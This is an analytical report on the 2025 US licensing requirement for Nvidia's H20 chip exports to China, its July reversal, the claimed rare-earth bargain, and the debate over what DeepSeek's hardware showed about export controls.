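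A bigger uncertainty is what counts as one system. BIS defines a system as a combination of items that "operate together to perform a function". Thousands of chips training a single model clearly meet that definition. A building full of chips doing inference may not, because the operator can run many independent copies of a model, each on a small group of chips. LMSYS, for example, needed only eight H20s to run DeepSeek's largest V4 model. If a company runs 5,000 H20s in groups of eight, BIS could regard them as one supercomputer or as 625 small systems. The rule therefore applies more clearly to training than to inference, the task the H20 does best.

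### The evidence about Tencent and DeepSeek

IFP also argued that Chinese companies had already broken the rule. In its summary, it stated as fact that Tencent had H20s at a site for training a large model, and said this very likely violated the rule. In its detailed analysis, however, it said only that Tencent may have used H20s to train the model, Hunyuan-Large. The code repository behind this claim contains instructions only for fine-tuning.

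The rest of the argument depends on how long Hunyuan-Large took to train, which Tencent has not disclosed. The training reportedly required 3.5 × 10²⁴ operations. IFP estimated that fewer than 2,700 H20s would need four to nine months to do this, depending on how efficiently Tencent used them, and thought it would be close to nine. DeepSeek trained V3, a model of similar size, in less than two months, so IFP concluded that Tencent had probably used a larger cluster.

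This argument is also weaker with ordinary 32-bit numbers. Tencent could then have used about 4,500 H20s without reaching the threshold, and training would have taken about five months at 40 percent of the chips' peak speed, or just over two at 90 percent. IFP's notes give a range of 67 to 151 days, which matches this larger cluster rather than the 2,700 chips in its main text. Five months is slow for a company with Tencent's resources, but not implausible.

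IFP wrote that the cluster used to train DeepSeek's V3 was "likely in breach" as well, but that claim depends even more on the choice of number format. DeepSeek says it used 2,048 H800s. By Nvidia's specifications, an H800 performs about 67 trillion ordinary 32-bit operations per second, so the cluster's total is 137 petaflops, which is below the limit for a supercomputer. In TF32, the total is about 1,000 petaflops, five times the limit. In any case, DeepSeek's cluster shows little about the H20, which is a different chip.

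When Reuters reported these claims, Nvidia declined to comment beyond its filing. Its later defenses of the H20 were mostly about markets. Kress told investors in May that Nvidia had sold the chip "with the approval of the previous administration", though the H20 had not needed a license. In July, after senators criticized the decision to resume sales, a company representative told The National (2025) that the H20 "helps America win the support of developers worldwide", but neither this statement nor Kress's addressed whether Tencent built a supercomputer.

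### Why the government used the supercomputer rule

Judging by the notice, supercomputers were probably not the government's only concern. BIS's definition of a supercomputer counts only operations per second, and the H20 is weak by that measure. But the notice identified chips by their memory and link speeds. Nellis and Freifeld pointed out that fast links help in a supercomputer, but the H20's memory bandwidth also made it attractive for inference.

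IFP wanted BIS to write a new regulation covering inference chips, possibly with a limit on memory bandwidth. As a short-term measure, it proposed an is-informed letter under the supercomputer rule, because BIS could send one immediately. That speed would have been especially useful to an agency short of staff and facing billions of dollars of pending orders. IFP's paper did not prompt the decision, since it came out on April 15, six days after the notice, but it does show that people in Washington saw the supercomputer rule as a convenient way to restrict inference chips.

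DeepSeek had also increased the political pressure. Senators Elizabeth Warren and Josh Hawley jointly called for controls on the H20 in February, and a congressional report on DeepSeek came out in the same week as Nvidia's filing. In *Nvidia takes a $5.5 billion hit from a new Trump ban* (Lim, 2025), Marc Einstein of the research firm Counterpoint said that DeepSeek's success with less powerful chips had alarmed the US government.

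Trade may also have played a part. The United States and China were in a tariff war, and Einstein, an analyst, predicted that any deal to end it would include chip controls. In April, however, the government did not publicly describe the H20 as leverage in trade talks.

### What the requirement cost Nvidia and AMD

In its April filing, Nvidia warned of a charge of up to $5.5 billion for H20 chips and parts that it had in stock or had committed to buy. The actual charge was $4.5 billion because the company could reuse some of the materials. The H20 had no market outside China, and Kress complained that the government had allowed no grace period for selling existing stock.

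The charge does not include lost sales. Nvidia (2025) reported that in the quarter ending April 27, it sold $4.6 billion of H20s before the requirement took effect and could not ship another $2.5 billion afterward. It expected to lose about $8 billion in H20 revenue the following quarter. These figures total $15.1 billion for the six months from late January to late July. That is close to the $16 billion to $18 billion in orders that anonymous sources had described, which makes those reports more credible.

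Nvidia could absorb the loss. Its revenue for the quarter was $44.1 billion, 69 percent more than a year earlier, and it forecast $45 billion for the next quarter even without the H20. The charge had a clearer effect on Nvidia's adjusted gross margin, the share of revenue left after production costs, which was 61.0 percent and would have been 71.3 percent without it. Huang was more concerned about future sales in China, where Nvidia expected the market for AI chips to grow to nearly $50 billion. He described that market as "effectively closed to US industry".

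AMD's charge was smaller than Nvidia's in dollars but similar as a share of quarterly revenue, at roughly a tenth. AMD had predicted a charge of up to $800 million, and AMD (2025) reported one of about that size for April to June. It had an operating loss of $134 million that quarter, but would have made an operating profit of more than $650 million without the charge. According to Counterpoint Research, AMD had also expected the license requirement to reduce its revenue by $700 million in that quarter and by $1.5 billion over all of 2025.

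## Why did Washington reverse itself in July 2025?

At a meeting with Jensen Huang on July 10, 2025, President Trump reportedly agreed to let H20 sales resume. Five days later, senior officials gave two main explanations. They said the H20 was a weak chip that would keep Chinese developers on American technology, and that Washington had included the chip in a deal for Chinese rare-earth magnets. Huang had been making a version of the first argument for months. The second is doubtful, because in June officials had denied any such trade, and Beijing did not confirm it in July.

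The government kept the license requirement and changed only its willingness to grant licenses, so the reversal was also narrower than headlines about a lifted ban suggested. It issued the first licenses in August.

### Huang's campaign

Huang made his case publicly and privately. On June 12 he told CNN that Nvidia would stop including China in its financial forecasts (Rogelberg, 2025). He also traveled with Trump, testified before Congress and courted business-friendly officials in the White House, according to a *New York Times* article excerpted in OODA Loop's *How Nvidia’s Jensen Huang Persuaded Trump to Sell A.I. Chips to China*. One ally was David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency.

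Huang argued that blocking American chips would push other countries toward Chinese ones and weaken American leadership in AI. Business Standard's *How Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang won over Trump who wanted to split* suggests that this argument gained support among Trump's advisers as Huawei unveiled a competing system and Chinese demand for AI computing grew.

Trump met Huang at the White House on July 10, according to Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang Meets With Trump Ahead of CEO's China Trip* (2025). Two people familiar with the meeting told the *New York Times* that it lasted nearly an hour, that Sacks was there to support Huang, and that by the end Trump had said Nvidia's chips could return to China.

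Huang played down his influence on Trump. "I don't think I changed his mind," he said in Beijing the following week (quoted in Windows Central, *I don't think I changed his mind*, 2025). He had good reason to be modest, since Senator Elizabeth Warren had just accused the administration of "appeasing" him.

### The trade talks in Geneva and London

Rare earths are 17 metals used in products such as cellphones, weapons and electric vehicles, and China dominates the market for them. On April 4 it imposed export controls on seven of them in response to Trump's tariffs, according to CSIS's *Trump Strikes a Deal to Restore Rare Earths Access*. American and Chinese officials agreed on a 90-day tariff truce in Geneva in May, but China was slow to license rare-earth exports afterward. Some American manufacturers began shutting down operations for lack of supplies, and Trump accused China of breaking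 the agreement.

In late May, BIS imposed new restrictions of its own on exports to China. The restrictions covered goods including jet engines and chip design software. BIS imposed them through is-informed letters, as it almost certainly had for the H20.

The two governments met again in London on June 9. That day Kevin Hassett, director of the White House's National Economic Council, said the United States would ease some semiconductor controls if China released rare earths. But he ruled out concessions on "very, very high end Nvidia stuff". That category includes the H20, according to Export Compliance Daily's *US Offers to Lift Some Chip Controls in Exchange for China Easing* (2025).

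On June 11, the day Trump described the new deal, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, one of the American negotiators, told a Senate subcommittee that "there is no quid pro quo in terms of chips for rare earths," as quoted in Export Compliance Daily's *US Not Easing Chip Export Controls to Get China's Critical Minerals* (2025). He cited the H20 requirement as evidence that the administration was tightening controls.

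On June 27, China's Commerce Ministry said the two sides had confirmed the details. China would approve eligible export applications, and in turn the United States would lift "a series of restrictive measures" (Fortune, 2025). On July 2, BIS withdrew its restrictions on chip-design software and a licensing requirement on ethane (Oman Observer, *US lifts curbs for chip design software due to trade war truce*, 2025), but it did not withdraw the H20 requirement.

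### The announcement and the wait for licenses

The public learned of the H20 decision on July 14, when Nvidia wrote on its blog that it was filing license applications and that the government had "assured" it of approval. AMD said it would resume shipping the MI308 once the Commerce Department approved AMD's applications.

Chinese companies rushed to order H20 chips, according to two anonymous sources in a Reuters story carried by Malay Mail (2025). One said that buyers had to register on a list that Nvidia kept. The sources said ByteDance and Tencent were applying, but ByteDance denied it.

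Nvidia could not have filled large orders immediately in any case. The Information, cited by S&P Global (2025), reported that the company had told Chinese customers its H20 stock was limited. The April restriction had left Nvidia without the production capacity at TSMC to make more quickly.

By the end of July, the government had still not issued any H20 licenses, sources told Reuters (reprinted by Marine Link as *US Commerce Disorganization Stalls Thousands of Export Approvals*, 2025). Thousands of other applications were also waiting, and one US official called the backlog the longest in more than three decades. The sources blamed turmoil at BIS, which had lost experienced staff. Some employees complained that Jeffrey Kessler, who had led the agency since March, micromanaged it. Earlier in the year, BIS had also suspended all license processing for months, according to Transport Topics'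 *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department*.

AMD was still waiting for licenses on August 5, when it left MI308 sales to China out of its third-quarter forecast. Huang met Trump again on August 6. Two days later, a US official told Reuters that the Commerce Department had started issuing H20 licenses (*US licenses Nvidia to export chips to China, official says*, 2025). News of the 15 percent payments followed within days.

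BIS issued the first H20 licenses about 25 days after Nvidia said it was applying. The agency had averaged 38 days per application in fiscal year 2023, before the backlog, so Nvidia's applications probably moved faster than most. This is unsurprising, since the president had approved the sales himself.

The government issued the first licenses in about the first eight days of August, judging by Nvidia's statements and the two Reuters reports. On Nvidia's *Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2025), held on August 27, Colette Kress said that the government "began reviewing licenses" in late July and that some customers had received them "over the past few weeks". Nvidia's quarterly report says that the government granted the licenses in August. Fortune (2025) wrote in late August that the government had started issuing licenses in July, but it probably confused the start of the review with the first approvals.

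### The "fourth-best" chip

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, who oversees BIS, defended the decision on CNBC on July 15. He said that the United States did not sell China its best, second-best or even third-best chips, only the "fourth one down", according to Quartz. China was capable of building its own chips, he said, so the United States should stay one step ahead and sell enough that Chinese developers "get addicted to the American technology stack". A technology stack is the set of chips, software and tools that developers build on. (The remark also caused offense in Beijing, which matters for what happened to the sales later.)

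Lutnick's ranking is fair only for computing power, where the H20 is far behind the H100, the H200 and Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips. The H20 had always been legal by that measure. The April notice instead identified restricted chips by their memory and link speeds, and the H20 reads its memory faster than the H100.

The H20's rank also can't explain the policy change, because the chip was the same in July as in April. Officials did change how they described it. In June, Bessent called the H20 "a very upper-end chip but not the highest-end chip". On July 15, Sacks called it "heavily deprecated". By August 13, Bessent was saying that it posed no national security issues, according to Export Compliance Daily (2025).

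Bessent gave a reason based on circumstances that could have changed since April. He said that the government would approve sales if it judged that Huawei and other Chinese companies already had an equivalent chip, and suggested that they did. Refusing licenses would then only reduce Nvidia's sales and encourage customers to buy Chinese chips. Export Compliance Daily's *US to Lift Export Curbs on Nvidia's H20 Chips to China* (2025) reports that he warned of a "digital Belt and Road", a reference to China's program of building infrastructure abroad.

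This seems to conflict with what Lutnick said the same day. Lutnick wanted to sell China something better than it could make, while Bessent asked whether China could already make something as good. The two positions are compatible if Huawei had a comparable chip but poorer software or too few chips to meet demand. But H20 sales would then fill a gap in China's supply, which is what opponents objected to. Representative John Moolenaar, the Republican chair of the House Select Committee on China, disputed that Huawei had a comparable chip. In a letter to Lutnick published by the House Select Committee on the CCP (2025), he wrote that the H20 significantly outperformed anything Huawei could produce.

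Within a week of Huang's meeting with Trump, both officials were on television making much the same case as Huang. This supports the *New York Times* account more than it supports Huang's claim to have changed nobody's mind. It doesn't prove that he persuaded them, since Sacks already agreed with him and others may have too.

### Was there a bargain over magnets?

Lutnick also told Reuters on July 15, "We put that in the trade deal with the magnets," but gave no details. He was more specific on CNBC, saying that the Biden administration had allowed H20 sales, that the Trump administration had "held it up", and that in the magnets deal it told the Chinese that sales would resume. Wccftech's *NVIDIA’s H20 Ban Lifted in High-Stakes Trade Talks For China’s Rare Earths* (2025) includes a partial transcript.

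Bessent called the H20 a "negotiating chip" that the United States had used in Geneva and London. When an interviewer asked whether there had been a quid pro quo, he said it was "all part of a mosaic". Sacks also described the decision as part of the overall trade negotiation.

These statements are hard to reconcile with those made in June. If the negotiators promised H20 sales in London, then Bessent gave a misleading answer when the Senate asked him about exactly this kind of exchange. Lutnick's June comments are easier to reconcile. According to Wccftech, he said the United States would not give China "our best chips", which did not rule out selling a weaker one.

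The sequence of events also makes a promise in London less likely. BIS lifted the software restrictions on July 2, within a week of the Chinese statement confirming the deal. The H20 decision came later and, according to the *New York Times*, at the end of a meeting with Nvidia. Bessent's condition that China already have an equivalent chip would also be odd if Washington had already promised the sales.

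On July 18, China's Commerce Ministry answered a reporter's question about the American claims. A spokesperson said that in early July the United States had lifted the restrictions discussed in London. The spokesperson treated the H20 as a separate matter, saying Washington had "taken the initiative" on it, as translated in Pekingnology's *U.S. greenlighted H20 chips export on its own initiative, China says* (2025). In *China denies asking for Nvidia H20 chip approval* (2025), Trivium China takes this to imply that Washington acted alone.

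The ministry asked Washington to remove more restrictions and objected to BIS's May guidance on Huawei's Ascend chips. It did not thank the United States for the decision, nor did it deny that the H20 had come up in the talks.

It looked better for American officials to present the decision as a trade than as a favor to Nvidia, and Chinese officials had little reason to admit that they had exchanged rare earths for a chip that Lutnick had just ranked fourth. Most likely, negotiators discussed the H20 in Geneva or London without agreeing to release it, and officials linked it to the magnets after Trump made his decision. A private promise is possible, but the only public evidence for it is statements made afterward by people who had reason to defend the decision.

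Rare earths may still have influenced Trump. According to a *Wall Street Journal* report cited by Wccftech, China had eased its controls for only six months, so Washington still had reason to keep Beijing satisfied after the London talks. Rhodium Group, a research firm, attributed the reversal partly to Nvidia's persuasion and partly to China's leverage over supplies of critical raw materials. On this view, Washington allowed H20 sales as a goodwill gesture to protect the deal, even if the deal never required them.

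The claim of a bargain mattered whether or not it was accurate, because the United States had traditionally kept national security controls out of trade negotiations, especially with China. Christopher Padilla, a former Commerce Department official, wrote that China had tried for more than 40 years to make these controls negotiable and had "finally succeeded". He expected allies to ask why they should restrict their own sales of chipmaking equipment to China if Washington was willing to trade away its own controls.

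### What did not change

In July, Nvidia received only an assurance about how the government would treat its license applications, and the Trump administration did not repeal any rule. By contrast, BIS had lifted a restriction on chip-design software earlier that month. Synopsys (2025), one of the largest makers of this software, said that BIS had rescinded its May letter "effective immediately", and the company began restoring access for Chinese customers.

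| | Chip-design software | H20 |
|---|---|---|
| Restriction begins | Late May 2025 | April 9, 2025 |
| What the government did in July | Withdrew the restriction | Kept the license requirement and promised approvals |
| What the seller needed next | No license under the withdrawn letter | Licenses covering particular products and customers |
| When sales could legally resume | July 2 | August, for customers covered by a license |

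Because H20 sales still required licenses, the government could choose the buyers, limit quantities or stop issuing licenses without writing a new rule. Divyansh Kaushik of the advisory firm Beacon Global Strategies told Reuters that the July decision's importance depended on how many chips the government allowed China to buy. The license requirement also gave Washington leverage when it asked Nvidia and AMD for a share of their revenue.

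Nvidia could still sell H20s without a license to customers the requirement did not cover. In the quarter that ended on July 27, it sold about $650 million worth to one customer outside China and none to customers based in China. By late August, it had not shipped any H20s under the new licenses.

### A policy without a published rule

BIS did not publish the April requirement or the July change as a regulation, so the public learned of both from Nvidia. Moolenaar responded on July 15 that he would ask the Commerce Department to clarify "NVIDIA's statement".

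The government had not published a rule, so it was hard to tell what the policy was. When licensing began in August, Reuters could not establish how many licenses the government had issued, which companies could buy the chips or how many they could buy. The government's original concern was that H20s might end up in a Chinese supercomputer. The reasons Lutnick and Bessent gave in July were about competition and trade, and did not explain why that risk had become acceptable.

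BIS handled the H200 more openly than the H20. It switched to case-by-case review in January 2026 through a published rule, announced in *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026). Companies and Congress can read the conditions in a published rule, although they can't learn from it who receives licenses. For the H20, they had to rely on Nvidia's disclosures and officials' remarks to the press. The agency's overall licensing figures were also out of date, because BIS had not published its annual reports for 2024 or 2025 when Transport Topics described the agency's problems in 2026.

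## Who in Washington argued which way, and what did they say DeepSeek showed?

Nearly everyone in the H20 debate wanted the United States to stay ahead of China in AI, and most also wanted to hold back Huawei. Opponents of the sales came from both parties and wanted to keep computing power out of China. The main supporters were Nvidia and senior Trump administration officials, who wanted Nvidia to take customers from Huawei. Both sides cited DeepSeek, but its hardware fits the opponents' account better. The company trained V3, the model underlying R1, on the H800, which Nvidia could legally sell to China until Washington tightened its rules in October 2023. DeepSeek's success is much weaker evidence about the H20, which is a different chip.

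### Two ideas of what a chip limit is for

Rhodium Group's *Back to the Future* calls the two approaches "freeze-in-place" and "sliding scale". Under freeze-in-place, which it attributes to the Biden administration, Washington sets a fixed cap on the chips China can buy, and the gap grows as American chips improve. Under a sliding scale, Washington lets Nvidia sell chips about as good as the best Chinese ones, and allows better ones as Huawei improves. The sliding scale follows an old principle of export control, foreign availability, which holds that there is little point in refusing to sell something the buyer can get elsewhere.

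John Moolenaar, the Republican chair of the House China committee, accepted part of the second approach. He proposed a limit just above what Chinese companies could make, which would rise as they improved, according to the House Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar Warns Against Undermining U.S. AI Advantage in Nvidia-China Review* (2025). He thought this would still take market share from Chinese chipmakers without contributing much to China's progress.

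Moolenaar's disagreement with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick was therefore largely about what China could make. On July 23, Lutnick said the H20 was comparable to Huawei's best chip, according to Export Compliance Daily's *More Lawmakers Scrutinize Move to Allow H20 Chip Sales to China* (2025). Moolenaar wanted Washington to compare the H20 only with chips that Chinese companies could buy in large numbers.

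The evidence supports Moolenaar on quantity. Rhodium Group cites an internal US government estimate that Huawei could make 200,000 Ascend chips in 2025. Other estimates, which count Huawei's stockpile from TSMC, reach 700,000 or more. Chinese companies ordered about 1.3 million H20s in early 2025 alone. Lutnick's claim about quality is harder to dismiss, because the Ascend 910C may have matched the H20 when serving many users at once.

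### The case against selling

Members of Congress asked for controls on the H20 well before April. In a letter released on January 30, 2025, Moolenaar and Raja Krishnamoorthi, the committee's senior Democrat, asked Michael Waltz, then the national security adviser, to consider restricting the chip (BusinessWorld, *Lawmakers urge Trump to consider new curbs on Nvidia chips*). Four days later, Warren and Hawley (2025) made the same request to Lutnick, who was still awaiting confirmation. The senators argued that computing power mattered at least as much for running AI models as for training them, and that access to the H20 would therefore determine how quickly China could use AI in its military and its surveillance system.

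Elizabeth Warren wrote to Lutnick again on April 15 (Senate Banking Committee, 2025). She pointed out that in December 2024 the Biden administration had banned exports to China of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory used in AI chips, but had left the H20, which contains that memory, unrestricted. She still urged Lutnick to act, evidently unaware that the government had notified Nvidia six days earlier.

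The fullest case against selling came after the July reversal, in a July 28 letter to Lutnick from 20 former officials, researchers and others. They included Matt Pottinger, a deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term, and Liza Tobin, who worked on China at the National Security Council under both Trump and Biden. The letter, available from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2025), contains four arguments.

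The signers' first argument was that the H20 would greatly help China's most advanced AI work, because reasoning models depend on inference. They wrote that the H20 outperforms the H100 at inference, which is true only with few users or very long contexts. Their source was the IFP paper from April. Tim Fist co-wrote that paper and also signed the letter, so the letter is not independent support for the claim.

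Second, they argued that every H20 used manufacturing capacity that could have produced chips for American companies. CSIS makes the same argument about all of Nvidia's sales to China since 2022, because demand has exceeded supply throughout. It quotes Oracle's co-founder Larry Ellison describing a dinner at which he and Elon Musk begged Huang for chips. This is a good argument against making new H20s, but it doesn't apply to those Nvidia already had in stock.

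The signers' third argument was that they expected the Chinese armed forces to use H20s and the models running on them, whoever bought the chips. They cited a US official's statement to Reuters that DeepSeek had willingly supported China's military and intelligence services. Nvidia replied to its July critics that the H20 "does not enhance anyone's military capabilities", according to The National, and that the government could see and control every H20 transaction. But a license application identifies a chip's buyer without identifying everyone who will later use the models running on it. Senator Jeanne Shaheen, a Democrat, asked Lutnick on July 30 what "guardrails" the administration had put in place.

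Finally, the signers warned that the reversal would weaken export controls in general. They said China and the 24 other countries that needed licenses for the H20 might press for more concessions. Lutnick answered that Washington had received rare-earth magnets in return, though the two governments probably never agreed to such a trade.

CSIS supported export controls but thought they could only slow China's progress, not stop it. Even that would require Washington to prevent large-scale smuggling and keep Huawei and its manufacturer SMIC from offering a good alternative to Nvidia. David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, also wanted to keep Huawei from succeeding, but by competing for its customers, whereas CSIS wanted to limit its ability to make chips.

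### The case for selling

Huang argued that China would have advanced AI whatever Washington did, so the only question was whose chips it would run on. According to Fortune (2025), he said on May 28, 2025, that the assumption that China could not make AI chips had always been questionable and was now "clearly wrong". He also warned that the controls were driving half of the world's AI talent to rivals. If developers wrote their software for Huawei's chips, Nvidia would lose those customers in other countries too.

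A week earlier, in Taipei, Huang had called the controls "a failure", according to Fortune (2025). Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95 percent to 50 percent since Joe Biden took office, and Huang said the controls had given Chinese companies more energy and government support. The drop fits his argument, but it happened while Nvidia was still selling reduced versions of its chips in China, first the A800 and H800 and then the H20, so those sales had not kept its customers from moving to Chinese suppliers.

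In July, Sacks argued that selling H20s would deprive Huawei of market share and help American companies compete abroad, according to Bloomberg Law's *Trump AI Czar David Sacks Defends Reversal of China Chip Curbs* (2025). Lutnick made a similar case and wanted Chinese developers to depend on American tools, but he had changed his mind since January. At his confirmation hearing that month, he told senators that DeepSeek's model ran on Nvidia chips and that China should "stop using our tools to compete with us", according to Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick Vows Stronger Curbs, Saying DeepSeek Isn’t ‘Above Board’* (2025).

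Rhodium agreed that the controls had sped up China's push to make its own chips but doubted that relaxing them would slow that push. It expected Chinese companies to buy the H20 because Nvidia's software was much easier to use, but also to keep investing in Huawei, since Washington had cut them off before and might do so again.

The sliding scale could even encourage that investment by giving Beijing another reason to support Huawei. If Washington allows better American chips whenever Chinese ones improve, Huawei's progress also gets China better chips from Nvidia. This is the strongest objection to Sacks's argument, and later events gave it some support. In December 2025, days after Trump said he would allow H200 sales, Sacks said of the Chinese, "They're rejecting our chips." Bloomberg Government's *China Is ‘Rejecting’ H200, Outfoxing US Strategy, Sacks Says* (2025) reports that he was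 unsure whether the strategy would work.

### What each side took from DeepSeek

Within ten days of R1's release in January 2025, analysts had drawn opposite conclusions from it. Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) argued that the controls had backfired. In its account, American labs had so much computing power that they had little reason to economize, while Chinese engineers had less and so had to find more efficient ways of training models. It predicted that China would inevitably learn to make leading chips as well, and would then have both the computing power and the better methods. Brookings therefore recommended domestic investment and light regulation over trying to hinder rivals.

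The article said this depended on whether DeepSeek's claims about its training costs were true. It also mentioned unconfirmed suggestions that the company had more computing power than it had disclosed.

CSIS replied that AI companies everywhere were already trying to become more efficient to save money. DeepSeek's parent company had worked on efficiency since before the controls existed. CSIS also argued that the controls should be judged against how far China would have got without them, and thought that China might already have been ahead of the United States in that case. That comparison is fair, but nobody can observe what would have happened. CSIS added that DeepSeek had published its methods, so American companies could use them too, on far more chips.

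The Foundation for American Innovation, a right-of-center think tank, wanted Washington to add the H20 to its export controls. It conceded that scarcity had forced DeepSeek to look for new techniques, but argued in *DeepSeek's Success Reinforces the Case for Export Controls* (2025) that nobody believed Meta or OpenAI would do better by giving up 90 percent of their computers.

Ball (2025) argued in *What DeepSeek r1 Means* that the controls could never have stopped a Chinese company from building one good model, because the main advance behind R1 was a training algorithm, and a government cannot stop talented researchers from discovering algorithms. The controls were meant to deny China the computing capacity to serve AI to millions of people. This is a reasonable account of why chips matter, but it makes the controls harder to judge, because no single Chinese model, however good, would count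 against them.

CSIS and the Foundation for American Innovation both cited DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng's complaint about chip bans as evidence that the controls had hurt the company.

### What DeepSeek's hardware shows

DeepSeek said that training V3 on 2,048 H800s took 2.788 million chip-hours. The table below shows SemiAnalysis's estimate of all the chips DeepSeek and its parent company had, alongside the dates of the export rules. The last column is calculated from Nvidia's published speeds for 16-bit numbers.

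| Chip | Estimated number | When Nvidia could sell it to China without a license | Share of total computing power |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 10,000 | Until the 2022 controls | 11% |
| H800 | 10,000 | Until the October 2023 rule | 36% |
| H20 | 30,000 | Until April 2025 | 16% |
| H100 | 10,000 | Never | 36% |

If the estimate is right, DeepSeek could have bought five-sixths of its chips legally, and those chips supplied nearly two-thirds of its computing power. This supports the argument that DeepSeek succeeded because Washington was slow to close the gap in its 2022 rule. R1 was therefore a poor test of the stricter 2023 rule, since a company that had stocked up on H800s could keep using them for years.

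The H100s are the main uncertainty. Nvidia could never legally sell them to China, so any that DeepSeek had must have reached it in violation of the controls. The technical evidence suggests that V3, at least, did not need them. According to CSIS, the analyst Ben Thompson noted that many of DeepSeek's techniques are designed to work around slow links between chips, a problem with H800s that H100s hardly have.

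Thompson's point also partly supports Brookings, because it suggests the 2022 controls directly influenced how DeepSeek designed its models. But the controls slowed the H800's links without reducing its computing power, so DeepSeek was working around a fairly mild restriction. A much stricter one would not necessarily have produced even better engineering.

DeepSeek also had more resources than early coverage suggested. The widely quoted training cost of $5.6 million covers only the final run of V3, not the experiments before it, and is based on an assumed rental price of $2 per chip-hour. SemiAnalysis estimated that DeepSeek and its parent company had spent $1.63 billion on servers, nearly 300 times as much, although the parent also used computers for trading. By the estimate in the table, they had the computing power of about 28,000 H100s, which was a lot for a small company but only a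 seventh of what Musk's xAI had in its Colossus cluster.

Warren and Hawley thought DeepSeek would probably have trained R1 less effectively if Washington had acted sooner. They blamed lobbying by Nvidia and other chipmakers for the year it took to restrict the H800. Lobbying may explain the delay, but by CSIS's account it did not cause the original gap in the rule.

None of this shows that H20s helped to build V3 or R1. The case for restricting the H20 therefore depended mostly on how many people and institutions in China would use DeepSeek's models, not on how DeepSeek had trained them. Rhodium attributes this conclusion to the more cautious supporters of controls.

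### "DeepSeek Unmasked"

On April 16, 2025, a week after the H20 notice and a day after Nvidia disclosed it, the House Select Committee on China published a bipartisan report called *DeepSeek Unmasked*. Only one of its four main findings was about chips. The committee also found that DeepSeek's app sent Americans' data to China through systems connected to state-owned China Mobile, and that the chatbot censored its answers as Chinese law required. It considered it "highly likely" that DeepSeek had trained its models on the outputs of American companies' models, in violation of the companies' terms. OpenAI had told the committee that DeepSeek employees got around its safeguards to extract its models' reasoning.

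The fourth finding was that DeepSeek had at least 60,000 Nvidia chips. The figure is the total from SemiAnalysis's January estimate, which the table above also uses, and not the result of the committee's own investigation.

The House Select Committee on China wrote that DeepSeek reportedly used "tens of thousands" of chips that were "currently restricted" from export to China. That was accurate on April 16, but only because "currently" covered chips that had been legal when Nvidia sold them, including 30,000 H20s that had needed a license for just one week. The committee's press release, *Moolenaar, Krishnamoorthi Unveil Explosive Report on Chinese AI Firm DeepSeek* (2025), went further, saying that DeepSeek had reportedly developed its system using more than 60,000 Nvidia chips, which it "may have" obtained by getting around the controls. SemiAnalysis had estimated how many chips DeepSeek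 could use, not how many it needed to develop a model.

The committee had better grounds for suspecting smuggling through Singapore. Customers there accounted for a large share of Nvidia's revenue, but shipments to Singapore made up less than 2 percent. Singapore had also charged three people in a case that the committee described as illegal chip exports to DeepSeek, though the Reuters headline it cited referred to a fraud case that the media had linked to Nvidia chips.

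The committee recommended that the government:

- keep the existing chip controls and extend them to chips that are good at inference or training, such as the H20;
- give BIS more money for analysis and enforcement, and reward whistleblowers who report violations;
- control remote access to data centers that use American chips, so that Chinese companies cannot simply rent what they are not allowed to buy;
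- require chips to report their location before BIS licenses exports to countries with a high risk of smuggling;
- ban federal agencies from buying Chinese AI models.

BIS had already carried out the part about the H20. Moolenaar and Krishnamoorthi also wrote to Nvidia, asking about customers in 11 Asian countries that had bought more than 499 AI chips since 2020. Nvidia replied publicly that it followed the government's directions "to the letter", and that the products associated with Singapore went to other places, including the United States and Taiwan, but not China (Claims Journal's *DeepSeek Poses ‘Profound’ Security Threat, US House Panel Claims*). Customers can be billed in one country and take delivery in another, which explains the gap between revenue and shipments, but someone could still have resold the chips to China later.

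A July 18 press release from Moolenaar's committee overstated the committee's April report, citing it as evidence that H20s had been "instrumental" in enabling R1. The report estimated that DeepSeek had 30,000 H20s but did not say whether it had used them to build R1. The release also said the H20 ban had closely followed the report, but BIS had notified Nvidia a week before the report came out.

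### Nvidia's technical help to DeepSeek

The committee later obtained internal documents from Nvidia, which Moolenaar described in another letter to Lutnick on January 28, 2026 (House Select Committee on China, 2026). Quoting the records, he wrote that Nvidia engineers had helped DeepSeek train its models much more efficiently through an "optimized co-design of algorithms, frameworks, and hardware". According to the records, V3 had needed only 2.788 million H800 hours. Nvidia had proposed offering DeepSeek's model to business customers in a ready-to-use package, and had used R1 to write some of its own chip software.

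These documents show that the two companies worked together, but the passages Moolenaar quotes do not establish how much Nvidia contributed. DeepSeek had already published the chip-hours figure in its V3 paper, where it also credited the savings to a "co-design of algorithms, frameworks, and hardware". Nvidia employees may have been repeating DeepSeek's description of its work.

Moolenaar acknowledged that DeepSeek was not on any US blacklist at the time, that nothing public identified it as a military contractor, and that Nvidia had given it the standard support for a commercial customer. He did not accuse Nvidia of breaking the law. He thought this made the problem worse, because if Nvidia could not tell that its customer's work would reach the Chinese military, its promises about future buyers meant little. He wanted strict enforcement of the rule against military use of the H200, even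 if that effectively ended H200 exports to China.

As evidence of military use, he cited research, including a Jamestown Foundation report on Chinese procurement records, that found DeepSeek's models in military hospitals and defense mobilization offices. But anyone can download these models, so an army could use them without DeepSeek's help. The claim that DeepSeek deliberately assisted the military rests mainly on the US official whom Reuters quoted in June 2025.

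Moolenaar quotes Nvidia as explaining that it worked with DeepSeek to promote the AI "ecosystem flywheel" and improve its own products. According to The Standard's *Nvidia discloses more China risks but CEO praises Trump*, Huang had similarly told investors in May 2025 that keeping open models such as DeepSeek's on Nvidia chips gave American companies valuable insight into where AI was heading. Moolenaar also quotes Huang as saying that "we don't have to worry" about China's armed forces using American chips. Nvidia and Moolenaar thus largely agreed about what had happened, but Nvidia saw a popular Chinese model that ran well on its chips as a success, while Moolenaar saw it as a failure of the export controls.

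### Why the split did not follow party lines

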